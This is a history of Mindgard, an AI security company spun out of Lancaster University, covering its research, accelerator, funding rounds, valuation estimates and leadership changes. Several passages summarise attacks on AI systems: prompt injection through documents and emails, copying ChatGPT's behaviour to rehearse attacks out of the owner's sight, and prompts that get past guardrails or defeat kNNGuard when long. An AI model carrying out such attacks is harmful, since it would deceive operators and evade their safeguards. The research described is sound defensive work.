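# Mindgard: how Lancaster University research became an AI security company

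## The Lancaster research behind Mindgard

Mindgard tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems for security weaknesses and sells protection against attacks on them. The company works from London and Boston, and in August 2026 it raised $30 million from investors, according to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*. Much of its business is AI red teaming, attacking an AI system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

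Mindgard is a spin-out from Lancaster University, in north-west England. A spin-out is a company that researchers or their university form to commercialise research done there, and the university often holds shares in it or licenses technology to it. Mindgard came out of the laboratory of Peter Garraghan, a computer scientist who founded the company with his colleague Neeraj Suri in May 2022.

The case for such a company is that ordinary security tools leave a gap. Firewalls block traffic from the wrong places and encryption hides data from anyone without the key, but neither helps much when the attack is a question typed into a chatbot. A public chatbot has to accept text from strangers, and a firewall often can't distinguish a harmful message from any other customer's. The best-known example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so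 that it acts against its operator's wishes. Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026) mentions documents, support tickets and emails as hiding places. The attack works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the document as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which instructions the model should follow.

In Lancaster University's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises $8M to revolutionise AI security*, Garraghan argues that all software carries risks, but that they appear differently in AI. He told Maddyness, a start-up news site, that the old principles of threat detection, data protection and risk assessment still apply, and that AI is still software and data running on hardware.

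### From data centres to AI security

Garraghan came to the subject from distributed systems, the study of how to make many computers work together as one. He took his doctorate at Leeds and is now a professor at Lancaster. Lancaster University's catalogue of his work, *Items where Author is "Garraghan, Peter"*, lists 70 items going back to 2011. Most are about cloud data centres, covering why machines in them fail, how much energy they waste, and why a few slow tasks hold up all the others.

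In 2021 Garraghan took up a £1 million fellowship from EPSRC, the UK's research council for engineering and the physical sciences. The fellowship was for green computing, as Lancaster University's *New research fellowship aims to turn ICT sustainability on its head* shows, although his biographies mention it next to his AI security work. He proposed data centres that adjust their code, hardware and cooling to the renewable power available at the time, with BT and the Science and Technology Facilities Council as partners.

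Sources differ on which companies Garraghan has worked with. According to *Cyber Innovation Series 2022/23* (2023), a profile from the public innovation network Innovate UK Business Connect, he has worked with HP, Google and BT, and this work informed the direction of the start-up. An older Lancaster University profile lists Microsoft, Nvidia, BT, the BBC and Alibaba among his collaborators. Only BT appears on both lists, though both may be incomplete. The Google connection may be two papers he co-wrote in 2013 on workloads in Google's cloud, but studying a company's data is not the same as working with the company.

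He says the turn to AI security came in 2016. He told Maddyness he had reasoned that AI would become as common as operating systems and would therefore attract attackers. A group of scientists and engineers then spent four years on laboratory research, with a data centre inside the lab to experiment on, before deciding to build a product. The timing agrees with a January 2023 report by Innovate UK Business Connect that the team had spent two to three years getting the research ready for market.

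Garraghan's published work on AI security starts later. Between 2016 and 2021 his papers were mostly about scheduling, energy and failure in data centres, with a handful on the security of cloud networks and industrial control systems. From 2020 several dealt with deep learning, but only as a computing workload, covering for instance how to share graphics processors between training jobs. His first listed paper on attacking an AI model dates from September 2022, four months after the company was formed. The projects listed on Lancaster University's *Professor Peter Garraghan* follow the same order, and the first on AI security began in April 2022.

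The 2016 date could still be right, since laboratories often work on a subject for years before they publish, and a group that hopes to sell its results has a reason to keep quiet. But for the years in between, outsiders have to rely mainly on Garraghan's account.

Suri's background is in cybersecurity. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, he holds a Distinguished Professorship and Chair in Cybersecurity at Lancaster, and both he and Garraghan have a record of creating university spin-outs, though it names none. Lancaster University's *Investment funding for Security Lancaster's secure AI spinout Mindgard* names the two as co-founders. Suri co-authored the group's early papers on AI security, and since 2024 he has worked with Garraghan on the National Edge AI Hub, a five-year project whose concerns include cyber disturbances and data quality.

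### Copying a model through its answers

The group first studied model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. The owner may have spent heavily on data and computing, while the thief pays only for the queries. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of such attacks as low to moderate and their consequences as high. The owner loses intellectual property, and the thief gains a copy on which to test attacks before using them on the original. Researchers also use the term more broadly to include attacks that work out a model's design from physical traces such as timing or memory use.

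In *PINCH*, Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues (2022) investigated why extraction succeeds against some models and fails against others. Most earlier studies had tried a single attack in a narrow setting. The group's software, also called PINCH, automatically loads a model, runs an attack and records the result. A user can launch a scenario from a browser or with ten lines of code. The group tested three attacks published by other researchers on 92 image-recognition models, which combined 21 designs with four standard image datasets. One attack, KnockOffNets, sends images to the target and trains a copy on the replies. The other two infer the model's design without using its replies. DeepSniffer uses the activity of the graphics processor, and DeepRecon uses traces in the main processor's cache.

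For KnockOffNets, the group measured fidelity, the share of test pictures that the copy and the original labelled the same way. The best results were 0.95 on handwritten digits, 0.52 on small photographs in 100 classes and 0.29 on photographs in 1,000 classes. Against a vision transformer, one of the newer designs in the study, fidelity never exceeded 0.18. Results for the hardware attacks were also uneven. DeepSniffer reached 0.78 on one graphics card but failed on models running in TensorFlow, a widely used software framework. DeepRecon identified the right family of designs 84% of the time on one Intel processor and 32% on another.

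The low scores are more informative than the high ones because the conditions favoured the attacker. KnockOffNets began with the same design as its target and had no query limit. Even an imperfect copy could still be useful for further attacks. Hackett and colleagues copied two small models, one for digits and one for ten celebrities' faces, and ran model inversion on the copies, an attack that reconstructs what a typical member of each class looks like. Digit shapes emerged from a copy made with 500 queries, while facial features took about 10,000.

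A year later the group used the same framework to attack a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. In *Model Leeching*, presented in October 2023, Birch, Hackett and colleagues targeted its ability to answer questions about a passage of text. They put each of about 100,000 questions from SQuAD, a public test set, into a template that asked for the exact answer and the sentence containing it, or the word "UNSURE". They got 83,335 usable replies in 48 hours for $50 and trained six small open models on them. The best model gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time and got 75% of the test answers exactly right, against ChatGPT's 74%.

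Lancaster University's *AI researchers expose critical vulnerabilities within major LLMs* (2023) put this as copying "chunks" of a large language model for as little as $50. That is fair so long as one remembers that the chunk is one narrow task. There is also a control experiment that takes off some of the shine. The group trained the same small models on SQuAD's own correct answers, with no help from ChatGPT, and these already resembled ChatGPT a good deal. Learning from ChatGPT's replies raised the exact-match similarity by 10.49% at most. Much of the 73% presumably reflects two models both being right. (Birch and colleagues also describe their copies as 100 times smaller than the original. Their own figures, 175 billion parameters against at most 123 million, make the gap more than a thousandfold.)

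The second half of the experiment matters more for a security company, because it showed that an attacker can test attacks on a cheap copy, out of the owner's sight, and carry some of the benefit over to the real target. A known attack adds a false but plausible sentence to the passage, and it fooled ChatGPT 26% of the time. When the group generated many such sentences, tried them on its copy, and sent ChatGPT only the ones that had worked best there, the success rate rose by 11%.

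Both papers and the models in them are now dated. The papers show that around the time Mindgard was founded, the people behind it had working software that automatically ran attacks on many models, and students who could extend it. That is a real technical basis for a testing company, but it is little evidence of how good the product is. The group did not test customers' systems, count false alarms or run a rival commercial tool alongside its own. It also did not measure the time saving that Innovate UK Business Connect attributed to the software in 2023, when it described six to nine months of assessment work being compressed into 60 seconds.

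### Guardrails

Since 2023 the group has published on defences as well as attacks. In one paper that Mindgard lists, using a compiler to rearrange a model's calculations cut the success of hardware-based copying by up to 43%. In another study, simple changes to the characters in a prompt and more elaborate algorithmic attacks got past six popular guardrails, the filters that screen prompts before they reach a model, in some cases every time.

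The group's most recent work is its own guardrail, *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026). It needs no training, whereas existing guardrails usually need training and then retraining whenever the policy changes. The researchers pass 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable prompts through an ordinary language model and store its hidden activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing each prompt. When a new prompt arrives, the guardrail finds the stored prompts with the most similar activations and checks whether they were acceptable. A small second model makes the same kind of comparison on the meaning of the sentence, and the more confident of the two results carries more weight. Changing the policy means changing the examples, which takes under ten seconds.

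Mindgard reports that kNNGuard averaged 87.4% across six kinds of prompt on F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Llama Nemotron Topic Guard, an existing guardrail, scored 82.7% and took more than twice as long per prompt. On coding and medical prompts, where the job is mostly to keep a chatbot on its subject, kNNGuard scored between 95.3% and 99.3%. The other three kinds are general safety, prompt injection, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. If 87.4% is a plain mean, kNNGuard averaged about 77% on these three.

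Long prompts are a further problem. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (November 2026) points out that the design assumes inputs of no more than 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. When the stored examples were short and the new prompts ran past 1,000 tokens, the half of the method that uses activations scored between 0.513 and 0.598 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. An instruction buried in a long document would arrive in a prompt like this. Mindgard presents kNNGuard as one control among several and does not claim that it solves AI defence.

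### "More than a decade" and "the world's largest"

Counting from 2016, the research was six years old when the company was formed, eight in 2024 and ten in 2026. The company's home page, *See Beyond the Prompt*, also gives 2016 as the Lancaster lab's starting year. Yet in 2024 Garraghan referred to "our ten years of experience in AI security research" in the Lancaster University announcement, and the university's case study, *Mindgard Ltd*, describes the product as "born from ten years of rigorous R&D in AI security". By March 2026 the figure had become "more than a decade" (Mindgard, 2026).

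The 2026 wording is only a slight stretch if it means research up to the present. It may also include the earlier careers of staff, since the March announcement mentions "offensive security expertise" alongside it. The ten years claimed in 2024 do not fit Garraghan's own date. The claim in Mindgard's *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents* that the company was spun out of more than a decade of work is the least plausible, because it would put the start of that work before mid-2012, when Garraghan was publishing on fault tolerance in cloud computing.

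The laboratory is now called the Secure AI Lab (SEAL), and it launched a website in May 2026 (*Website Launch!*, 2026). Garraghan heads the lab. He remained a professor while he ran Mindgard and still is one as the company's Chief Science Officer. SEAL's *Our Team* page lists 13 people: Garraghan, his co-director Zhengxin Yu, one postdoctoral researcher and ten PhD students. Some of them work on other topics, including the energy use of AI models and the hardware of national networks. Lewis Birch, who led the *Model Leeching* paper, and William Hackett, who led the *PINCH* paper, are both PhD students in the lab and founding engineers at Mindgard.

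Thirteen is a respectable size for a university group, but it is hard to reconcile with "the world's largest AI security lab", as Mindgard (2026) described it in August. The March announcement had given that title to Lancaster University as a whole. In 2023, Archie Muirhead of the investment firm IQ Capital made a milder claim in a Lancaster University announcement, praising "a world-leading AI security lab at Lancaster". Unlike "world-leading", which is an opinion, "largest" can be checked by counting. Lancaster does have AI security researchers outside SEAL's list, such as Edward Austin, lead author of the review in Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify 'blind spots' in AI security research*. Including them would raise the number, but a fair comparison would also have to count other universities and the security teams inside large AI companies in the same way, which nobody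 appears to have done.

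## From research project to funded company, 2022 to 2023

Garraghan and Suri incorporated Mindgard on 20 May 2022. Almost fifteen months later, on 18 August 2023, it received its first money from professional investors when two venture capital firms bought about £3 million of new shares. For most of the time in between, the work stayed at Lancaster University. Garraghan told Maddyness that grants had paid for much of the early research, but he didn't say which ones.

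### PINCH enters an accelerator

The UK government's Cyber Security Academic Startup Accelerator Programme (CyberASAP) helped turn the research into a business. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, ran the competition for places. Applicants needed the backing of their university's technology transfer office, which handles patents, licences and spin-outs, according to Innovate UK's *Cyber security academic startup accelerator programme 2022-23* (2022). Applications closed on 2 March 2022, so Lancaster must have supported the commercial plan at least eleven weeks before the company existed.

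The team entered under the name PINCH, after its software for running model extraction attacks. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Cyber Security Academic Startup Accelerator Programme (CyberASAP) reveals 2022/23 cohort* (2022) lists the project as a technology for understanding "the Risks of Deep Learning Model Stealing". In April and May, each team worked out its value proposition, or who would buy the product and why, and pitched it to independent judges. Teams that passed spent June and July on market validation, checking whether those buyers wanted the product, and then pitched again. The most promising teams went on to a second phase, with money to build a proof of concept, a working demonstration for investors.

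The first pitches were due on 30 and 31 May. Garraghan and Suri registered Mindgard ten days earlier, so they must have decided to form a company before the judges' verdict. CyberASAP may still have shaped what the company sold. By September 2022, when the organisers picked 15 of the 28 starting teams for the second phase, Lancaster's project had become "PINCH: Cyber Security Threat Assessment for AI" (Innovate UK Business Connect, *CyberASAP Announces a Record Fifteen Academic Teams*, 2022). Its scope had widened from one kind of attack to the risks of AI in general during the months when the programme had the team talking to possible customers.

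Innovate UK Business Connect's *Preview the latest Cyber innovations at CyberASAP Demo Day* (2023), posted on 23 January, still uses the project's old name, PINCH. Eight days later, the same organisation introduced the project as Mindgard.

### An idea that was already a company

In that second article, Innovate UK Business Connect wrote that the team wanted investors so that the idea could "grow into a company" by the middle of 2023, when the company was already eight months old. The article also calls Mindgard "a Deep Tech company", so the writer almost certainly knew that the company existed.

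The programme's rules probably explain it. CyberASAP took applications from people at UK academic institutions, so a start-up could not have entered. It paid its grants to the institutions, which had to declare that they would not use the money to gain a selective commercial advantage. The project the team was showing investors was formally Lancaster's, and the company that existed alongside it was probably little more than a shell. Companies House lists only two directors for 2022, Garraghan and Suri. Both gave university addresses, and Suri's was that of the university's Enterprise and Innovation Services. On this reading, "grow into a company" meant acquiring money, staff and customers.

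Mindgard pitched eighth of fifteen at Demo Day on 22 February 2023, held at Level 39, a business centre in London's Canary Wharf. Its page in CyberASAP's *Demo Day Programme 22/23* (2023) advertises software and consultancy for businesses that use AI, and lists technology and defence companies among the targets. The page describes the software as working and the team as "Seeking investors to help grow into a company". The only contact detail is Garraghan's university email address.

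Like the January article, the page mentions interest from several investors, so some investors knew about Mindgard before it went on stage. It is unclear whether they included IQ Capital and Lakestar, which eventually invested. The money arrived six months after Demo Day, a little later than the team had hoped.

### What the supporters provided

The first phase of CyberASAP paid up to £32,000 per project, with a limit of £16,000 for each two-month stage. The money covered only salaries, travel within the UK, accommodation and living costs. Participants had to be free to work on the project at least two days a week. Garraghan, who was also running a laboratory and teaching, told Maddyness that he "basically did two full-time jobs".

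Lancaster and Innovate UK have not publicised the size of the second-phase grant. As a rough guide, Innovate UK's *Results of Competition* (2020) lists an award of £58,288, made two years earlier, for a project at Edinburgh Napier University. If Lancaster received about the same, CyberASAP's grants totalled at most about £90,000, around 3% of what the seed investors later paid.

CyberASAP's training may have helped Mindgard more than its funding did. Garraghan told Entrepreneur UK, in *Is AI Security the Next Frontier in Tech?*, that a university spin-out takes more than research skills, and that he had to raise capital, refine the value proposition and get the technology ready for demonstrations. The last two tasks make up most of the CyberASAP syllabus. The UK government's *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025) concluded that the organisers had delivered the programme as intended and that participants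 found the support useful and of very high quality. Those findings cover the programme as a whole, and it is not known how Mindgard would have done without it.

CyberASAP counts Mindgard as a success. Its former participants had raised more than £19 million by the 2023 Demo Day, and CyberASAP's *Demo Day Programme 2024* (2024) put the figure at more than £23 million. Mindgard's £3 million could account for most of that rise. Innovate UK Business Connect's *The future of cybersecurity is right here, right now* (2025) lists Mindgard as one of six notable alumni. It reports that more than 170 teams had taken part by February 2025 and had formed 32 companies, which means fewer than one team in five had produced a company.

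When Lancaster University announced the seed round, it thanked several other supporters but gave no amounts for any of them:

- Higher Education Innovation Funding is government money that English universities receive by formula for work with business and the public. Each university decides how to spend its share, so this was Lancaster's own choice to back Mindgard.
- An Impact Acceleration Account is a block grant from EPSRC that a university divides among projects that are trying to get research into use. Lancaster now leads a £4.9 million scheme of this type for seven universities, described in Lancaster University's *University-led £4.9 million initiative to turbocharge North West England’s cyber ambitions*, but it came later and is not the one that helped Mindgard.
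- Plexal is a London innovation hub. In 2022 it chose 35 young companies for Cyber Runway, which Computer Weekly described as the largest government-backed accelerator of its kind in the UK. Plexal also helped to deliver CyberASAP, and the announcement leaves open which kind of help Mindgard received.
- Nvidia Inception and Microsoft's Founders Hub are free membership schemes for start-ups. Nvidia's offers training, discounts and introductions to investors, and Microsoft's offers cloud computing credits, software and advice. Neither company takes shares in return, and both schemes have admitted thousands of start-ups, so membership says little about how good a company is.

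### Lancaster's rights in the technology

Lancaster University's *IP Policy* (2019) gives the university ownership of its employees' software and of what they invent in their normal duties or with its resources, though academics keep the copyright in their papers. PhD students initially own their work but must transfer it to the university in several situations, such as when it builds on intellectual property that staff created. This requirement would probably have applied to any student who worked on PINCH. Garraghan and Suri therefore could not have taken the software to the company without a licence or a transfer of ownership.

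The policy leaves the terms of each spin-out to negotiation, but it describes the usual arrangement. The university and the inventors both take shares of the same class when the company forms, so that later investment dilutes everyone equally. Inventors who hold shares in the company get none of the university's income from it, whereas they would otherwise receive at least 70% of the university's net revenue from the invention. If the university doesn't want to develop an invention, the inventors can ask to take over the rights, typically in return for 5% of net revenue.

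Neither Lancaster nor Mindgard has announced which of these arrangements applied, what the licence costs if there is one, or whether the university received shares. Lancaster University's *Response to Implementation Plan*, a later reply to a government review of spin-outs, puts the university's stakes at 8% to 19% in general and never above 25%. Those figures describe its usual practice and don't establish its stake, if any, in Mindgard, which formed before the review. The free summaries of the company register don't establish it either. Comptrack, a website that republishes register data, counted 20 shareholders in mid-2026 but names only Garraghan and a later investor.

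### Who founded Mindgard

Sources differ on who founded Mindgard. In September 2023 Lancaster University named three founders: Garraghan, as chief executive and chief technology officer; Suri, as "CSO"; and Steve Street, who ran operations and was also "CRO", which in a start-up usually means chief revenue officer. IQ Capital's *Mindgard raises £3m to bring security to AI* (2023) is the same press release, and Tech.eu's *UK-based Mindgard tackles security for the AI space with £3M* (2023) also names all three. *Mindgard Spinout*, from the university's security institute, leaves out Street. When the university announced the next funding round, in 2024, it described Garraghan as the man "who founded Mindgard", and the company now names only him as founder.

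The register gives a clearer order of events.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2022 | Garraghan and Suri become the first directors |
| 31 March 2023 | Suri ceases to be a person with significant control, and Street takes his place |
| 15 May 2023 | Street becomes a director and company secretary |
| 18 August 2023 | The seed round closes. Suri leaves the board, and Street ceases to be a person with significant control |

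Garraghan has been a person with significant control of Mindgard since its first day. UK companies must declare anyone who controls them in this way, usually because that person holds more than 25% of the shares or votes.

By this record, Garraghan and Suri founded the company. Street does not appear in the CyberASAP material of January and February 2023, which describes a team led by the two professors. He joined the board a year after incorporation and left it in October 2025. But he joined before the investors and, if his control came from shares in the usual way, he held more than a quarter of the company. Start-ups often call such a person a co-founder, and Beauhurst's *Mindgard*, a profile from a company data firm, still gives all three men that title. It seems fair to say that two academics founded Mindgard and that Street was a founding executive of the business that investors bought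 into. Accounts that name only Garraghan as founder reflect who led the work and stayed with it, but they leave out Suri, who was a director from the first day.

Suri's reasons for stepping back are not public. His departure from the board need not mean there was a quarrel, since investors commonly want a small board and he had a university chair to return to. The press release called him CSO eighteen days after he ceased to be a director, so he evidently kept some role for a while. Two new directors joined on the day he left the board: a company that IQ Capital uses to hold its directorships, and Christina Franzeskides, whose occupation is listed in the register as "Investor". The board then had two executives and two directors from the investors' side.

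### The seed round

On 5 September 2023, Mindgard announced a £3 million seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares to professional investors. The round had closed on 18 August, and the money came from two European venture capital firms, IQ Capital and Lakestar. IQ Capital, founded in 2007 in London and Cambridge, specialises in companies built on new science and engineering, and managed more than $1 billion at the time. Mindgard planned to spend the money on launching its platform and expanding in the UK. According to the announcement, intelligence organisations were already using the product.

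Nobody announced a valuation, but the share filings allow a good estimate. Comptrack lists two issues of shares on 18 August, one of 671,337 and one of 142,638, both at £3.765 a share. Together that is 813,975 shares and about £3.06 million, which matches the announcement. (Lancaster University's case study gives $4 million, the same sum in dollars with some generous rounding.)

The missing number is how many shares existed beforehand. A filing for August 2025 gives the company's total share capital as £3,468.035. Each share has a face value of a tenth of a penny, so there were 3,468,035 shares by then. Comptrack lists 1,943,035 shares issued from the seed round onwards, and subtracting them leaves exactly 1,525,000. At the seed price this gives:

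| | Shares | Value at £3.765 each | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 1,525,000 | £5.74m | 65.2% |
| New shares | 813,975 | £3.06m | 34.8% |
| After the round | 2,338,975 | £8.81m | 100% |

The company was worth about £5.7 million before the investment and £8.8 million after it, and the buyers of the new shares took about 35% of the company.

This is an inference from share counts. It would be wrong if the company had cancelled shares or issued others that Comptrack's list leaves out. Comptrack also needs some care as a source, because its page mixes real filings with sample revenue figures that cannot be Mindgard's. Still, an error would be unlikely to produce such a round number. Beauhurst gives an undated valuation of £8.81 million, but that figure may well come from the same filings, in which case it supports the arithmetic but adds little evidence that the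 share counts are right. The calculation also ignores share options, which would slightly reduce each existing shareholder's percentage once staff used them.

On this estimate, Street could have dropped off the list of controllers on 18 August without selling any shares. The new shares alone would have reduced any holding of between 25% and about 38% to 25% or less. If Lancaster took a stake in its usual range of 8% to 19%, and still had that proportion when the round began, the same estimate puts the value of its holding at roughly £460,000 to £1.1 million at the seed price.

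How the two firms divided the new shares is not public, but they may not have simply taken one block each. The larger block was 28.7% of the enlarged company, which would ordinarily make a single owner a person with significant control, yet no investor appears on Comptrack's list. This is only a hint, because funds often hold shares through several entities.

Mindgard was still tiny at the end of 2023. It apparently had five employees and £2.37 million in the bank on 31 December, based on the changes between its 2023 and 2024 accounts reported by Endole, another company data site.

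## Growth, new leadership and the move to London and Boston

According to Endole, Mindgard moved its registered office from Morecambe, near Lancaster University, to 34 Lime Street in the City of London on 18 May 2023, three days after Steve Street became a director. The seed money had not yet arrived. By September the university was calling Mindgard a "London-based firm".

A registered office is only the address for official post. CorpSignals, another company data site, describes this one as probably virtual because 21 companies share it. The evidence for a workplace in Canary Wharf, further east, is better. Mindgard's *Get in touch with our team today* gives a UK address on the 24th floor of One Canada Square. Level39, the business centre where the team had pitched at Demo Day, occupies that floor and two others. Mindgard most likely has desks or a small office there.

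Some of the team stayed in Lancaster. Garraghan has described travelling constantly from the city, and in early 2025 Companies House still listed his address as InfoLab21, the university's computing building. Two of the founding engineers are PhD students in his laboratory. London seems to have been a second base, closer to customers and investors. The company has not said how many of its UK staff work in each city.

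### Outside hires and an award

In 2024 Mindgard began to recruit managers from established security companies. *Benji Weber joins Mindgard as VP Engineering* (Jacob, 2024) reported one of the first appointments in February. Weber came from Snyk after leading several engineering teams there. Snyk makes tools for finding flaws in software as developers write it.

The same year, Mindgard won "UK's Most Innovative Cyber SME", a competition for micro, small and medium-sized security businesses at the Infosecurity Europe trade show. According to Lancaster University, fourteen finalists exhibited and presented their products, and a panel of security experts chose the winner for innovation. The university doesn't mention a technical test, so the prize is evidence that specialists liked the idea and the presentation, but not of how many weaknesses the software found or missed.

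### The $8 million round

Mindgard raised $8 million (£6.5 million) in December 2024 in a round led by .406 Ventures, a Boston venture capital firm. Atlantic Bridge and Willowtree Investments also joined, and the two seed investors, IQ Capital and Lakestar, invested again. Lancaster University said the money was for research and development and entry into North America.

Alongside the funding, Mindgard appointed Dave Ganly, a former director of product at the communications software company Twilio, as head of product. It also appointed Fergal Glynn, former chief marketing officer at the data security company Next DLP, as vice president of marketing. They were to lead the American expansion, with what BusinessCloud called "a leadership presence in Boston".

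As with the seed round, nobody announced a valuation, but the share filings again allow an estimate. Comptrack lists two share issues on 17 December 2024, totalling 1,113,473 shares, or about 32% of the company afterwards. It gives only their face value, which cannot be what investors paid if these shares raised the money. If the whole £6.5 million bought these shares, investors paid about £5.84 each, compared with £3.765 in 2023, and the company was worth about £20 million after the round.

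Comptrack credits .406 Ventures with 556,738 shares, almost exactly half of the new ones. This supports the reading above, since one would expect that proportion if the lead investor put in $4 million and the others supplied the rest. The estimate would still be off if some of the shares went to staff, or if part of the $8 million took another form, such as a loan.

### Staff, cash and borrowing

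Mindgard's accounts for 2024 show that its average number of staff rose from 5 to 11 and its cash rose from £2.37 million to £7.01 million. Most of the extra cash must have come from the December investors. If all £6.5 million of their investment had arrived by the end of the year, Mindgard spent about £1.9 million more in 2024 than it received from other sources. At that rate the balance would have lasted more than three years, though expanding into the United States was bound to increase spending.

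The accounts don't give revenue, which small companies may leave out of their public filings. LeadIQ, a sales data company, puts it at between $1 million and $10 million a year.

Staff figures after 2024 are also estimates. LeadIQ's *Mindgard Employee Directory* listed about 21 people in October 2025, and the company's later profile listed about 29 in April 2026. These counts are probably too high, because the October list includes Neeraj Suri, who had left the board two years earlier, and Tom Axbey, who is a director rather than an employee. Beauhurst placed Mindgard in the 10 to 24 employee band in August 2026. A figure in the twenties seems reasonable for the months before the latest funding.

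The figures on Endole and Comptrack stop at the end of 2024. Mindgard's next accounts cover the first full year of its American expansion. The company extended that accounting period by a month, to 31 January 2026, and the accounts were due at Companies House by 31 October 2026.

Mindgard has also given lenders or other creditors a claim on its assets, known in the UK as a charge, which works somewhat like a mortgage. It registered one charge on 24 January 2025 and two on 10 October 2025, and Comptrack counted four outstanding in June 2026. Neither Endole nor Comptrack names the holder.

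The most likely explanation is venture debt, a loan that a young company takes out alongside money from selling shares. The January charge came five weeks after the $8 million round, which is consistent with this. But a charge can also secure something routine, such as a rent deposit, and it doesn't show how much a company has borrowed. Mindgard's total liabilities were only £291,000 at the end of 2024, so any large loan came later.

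### A new chief executive and a Boston headquarters

Garraghan was still running the company in January 2025. In UKTN's *Mindgard founder* (2025), he said the job involved "a tremendous amount of trial by fire" and wished he had avoided more of the activities likely to waste effort. By October he had handed the job to someone else.

The board changed first, when Greg Dracon, a partner at .406 Ventures, joined on the day the company issued the December shares. Over the next ten months, the proportion of board members from the American software business grew.

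| Date | Change on the board |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Christina Franzeskides leaves |
| 17 December 2024 | Greg Dracon joins |
| 2 April 2025 | Tom Axbey joins |
| 15 September 2025 | James Brear joins |
| 3 October 2025 | Steve Street leaves |

Axbey had been chief executive of CloudHealth, a cloud management company with more than 12,000 customers. After VMware bought CloudHealth, he stayed on as a general manager at VMware. Mindgard did not publicise his appointment until July, when it also introduced Aaron Portnoy as head of research and innovation. SecurityBrief UK's *Mindgard appoints industry veterans to lead AI security expansion* (2025) covered both appointments.

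Portnoy's background was in finding security flaws in ordinary software. He had run the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that handles flaws unknown to a product's maker, and had designed and judged the first six Pwn2Own contests, in which hackers win prizes for demonstrating such flaws. He also co-founded Exodus Intelligence, which specialised in information about exploits, and built the research programme at Randori before IBM bought the company.

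On 7 October 2025, Mindgard (2025) announced that Brear was its new chief executive and that Garraghan would become chief science officer. Brear had most recently led Swimlane, which sells software for automating security work. Before that he ran Veriflow, which VMware bought, and Procera, which the investment firm Francisco Partners bought. In the same announcement, Mindgard introduced Rich Smith, a security researcher who had held senior positions at Duo Labs, Etsy and Crash Override, and made Boston its US headquarters.

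Mindgard said Brear was taking over as the company moved "from breakthrough innovation to large-scale deployment", and that Garraghan would concentrate on long-term research. This is believable, since Garraghan, a professor, had told Maddyness that he was doing two full-time jobs. Investors also commonly want an experienced manager once a company starts selling to large customers, and the order of the board appointments suggests that they had some influence here. Both explanations could be true, and neither Garraghan nor the investors have said publicly who first proposed the change.

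Street's departure is harder to follow. In July 2025 Mindgard still presented him as a co-founder and offered meetings with him at Black Hat USA, a security conference in early August. He left the board on 3 October. Four days later the company announced Brear's appointment and didn't mention Street. Leaving the board doesn't necessarily mean he left his job, but he no longer appears among the company's leaders.

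As of November 2026, Mindgard lists six people in its leadership:

- James Brear, Chief Executive Officer
- Peter Garraghan, Chief Science Officer and founder
- Aaron Portnoy, Chief Product Officer
- Sasha Polishchuk, vice president of engineering
- Rich Smith, vice president of research
- Fergal Glynn, Chief Marketing Officer

Portnoy has therefore moved from research to product, and Glynn has risen from vice president. Ganly, whom the company hired in 2024 to run product, is not on the list. The list also includes no chief operating officer, which was Street's job, and the company has not said who took over his work.

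Garraghan remained a director after the handover and still has considerable influence. According to Comptrack, he held 794,610 shares in June 2026, more than .406 Ventures. Comptrack puts this at 24.7% of the company, but it is closer to 23% of the 3,468,035 shares in the latest filing. The register lists him as a person with significant control, holding between 25% and 50%. That entry may be out of date, or his voting rights may differ from his share of the total.

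The Boston headquarters is at 470 Atlantic Avenue, a waterfront building where .406 Ventures has an office on the 12th floor, according to Private Equity International's *406 Ventures*. Mindgard gives no floor number, so it could be using its investor's space or renting separately. The company had few people in the United States when it opened the headquarters. LeadIQ's directory from that autumn has 17 staff profiles in the UK and 5 in the US, and lists Brear in Colorado.

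Sources differ on where Mindgard is now based. The company's contact page lists Boston as its "HQ" and Canary Wharf as its "UK address". Lancaster University calls it "London and Boston-based", and SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026) gives both cities as headquarters. The UK-registered company, Mindgard Ltd, still has its registered office in Lime Street. Mindgard now appears to want customers to think of it as based in Boston, and to expect to do more of its hiring there.

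### The Series A

On 12 August 2026, Mindgard (2026) announced that it had closed a $30 million Series A, the larger round that usually follows seed funding and pays for growth. Album VC led the round and Karma Ventures joined, both as new investors. Earlier investors .406 Ventures, Atlantic Bridge, IQ Capital and Lakestar also took part. The announcement does not list Willowtree Investments, which had joined in 2024. Mindgard plans to spend the money on product, engineering, sales and marketing.

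| Round | Lead or main investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | IQ Capital and Lakestar | £3 million (about $4 million) |
| December 2024 | .406 Ventures | $8 million (£6.5 million) |
| August 2026 | Album VC | $30 million (£22.2 million) |
| Total | | about $42 million (£32 million) |

Mindgard raised more than 70% of its funding to date in one round, four years after the company was formed. It has had little time to show results from that money.

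Mindgard's own timeline lists only one seed round, in 2024. It omits the 2023 investment that first took the company out of the university, although the university called that investment seed funding at the time. Mindgard may now think of the $8 million round of 2024 as its real seed round, since the announcement gave it no name, the next round was the Series A, and investors use these labels loosely.

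IQ Capital's portfolio page labels Mindgard "exited", which would normally mean that the firm had sold its stake, but the label is probably a mistake. Beaconstone VC's *IQ Capital*, a tracker that marks the firm's exits, showed none for Mindgard in April 2026. IQ Capital's *Mindgard raises $30m Series A* (2026), posted on 13 August, listed the firm among the existing investors putting in money. The portfolio entry is also out of date in at least one respect, since it still names Garraghan as chief executive.

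Lancaster University described the round as among the largest Series A investments in a UK-based cybersecurity company. Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, reported that Geordie AI, a London company that monitors and controls AI agents, had raised the same amount three months earlier, in May. People in the business believed that was Europe's largest Series A for a cybersecurity start-up, so Mindgard appears to have equalled the record, which makes the university's description credible.

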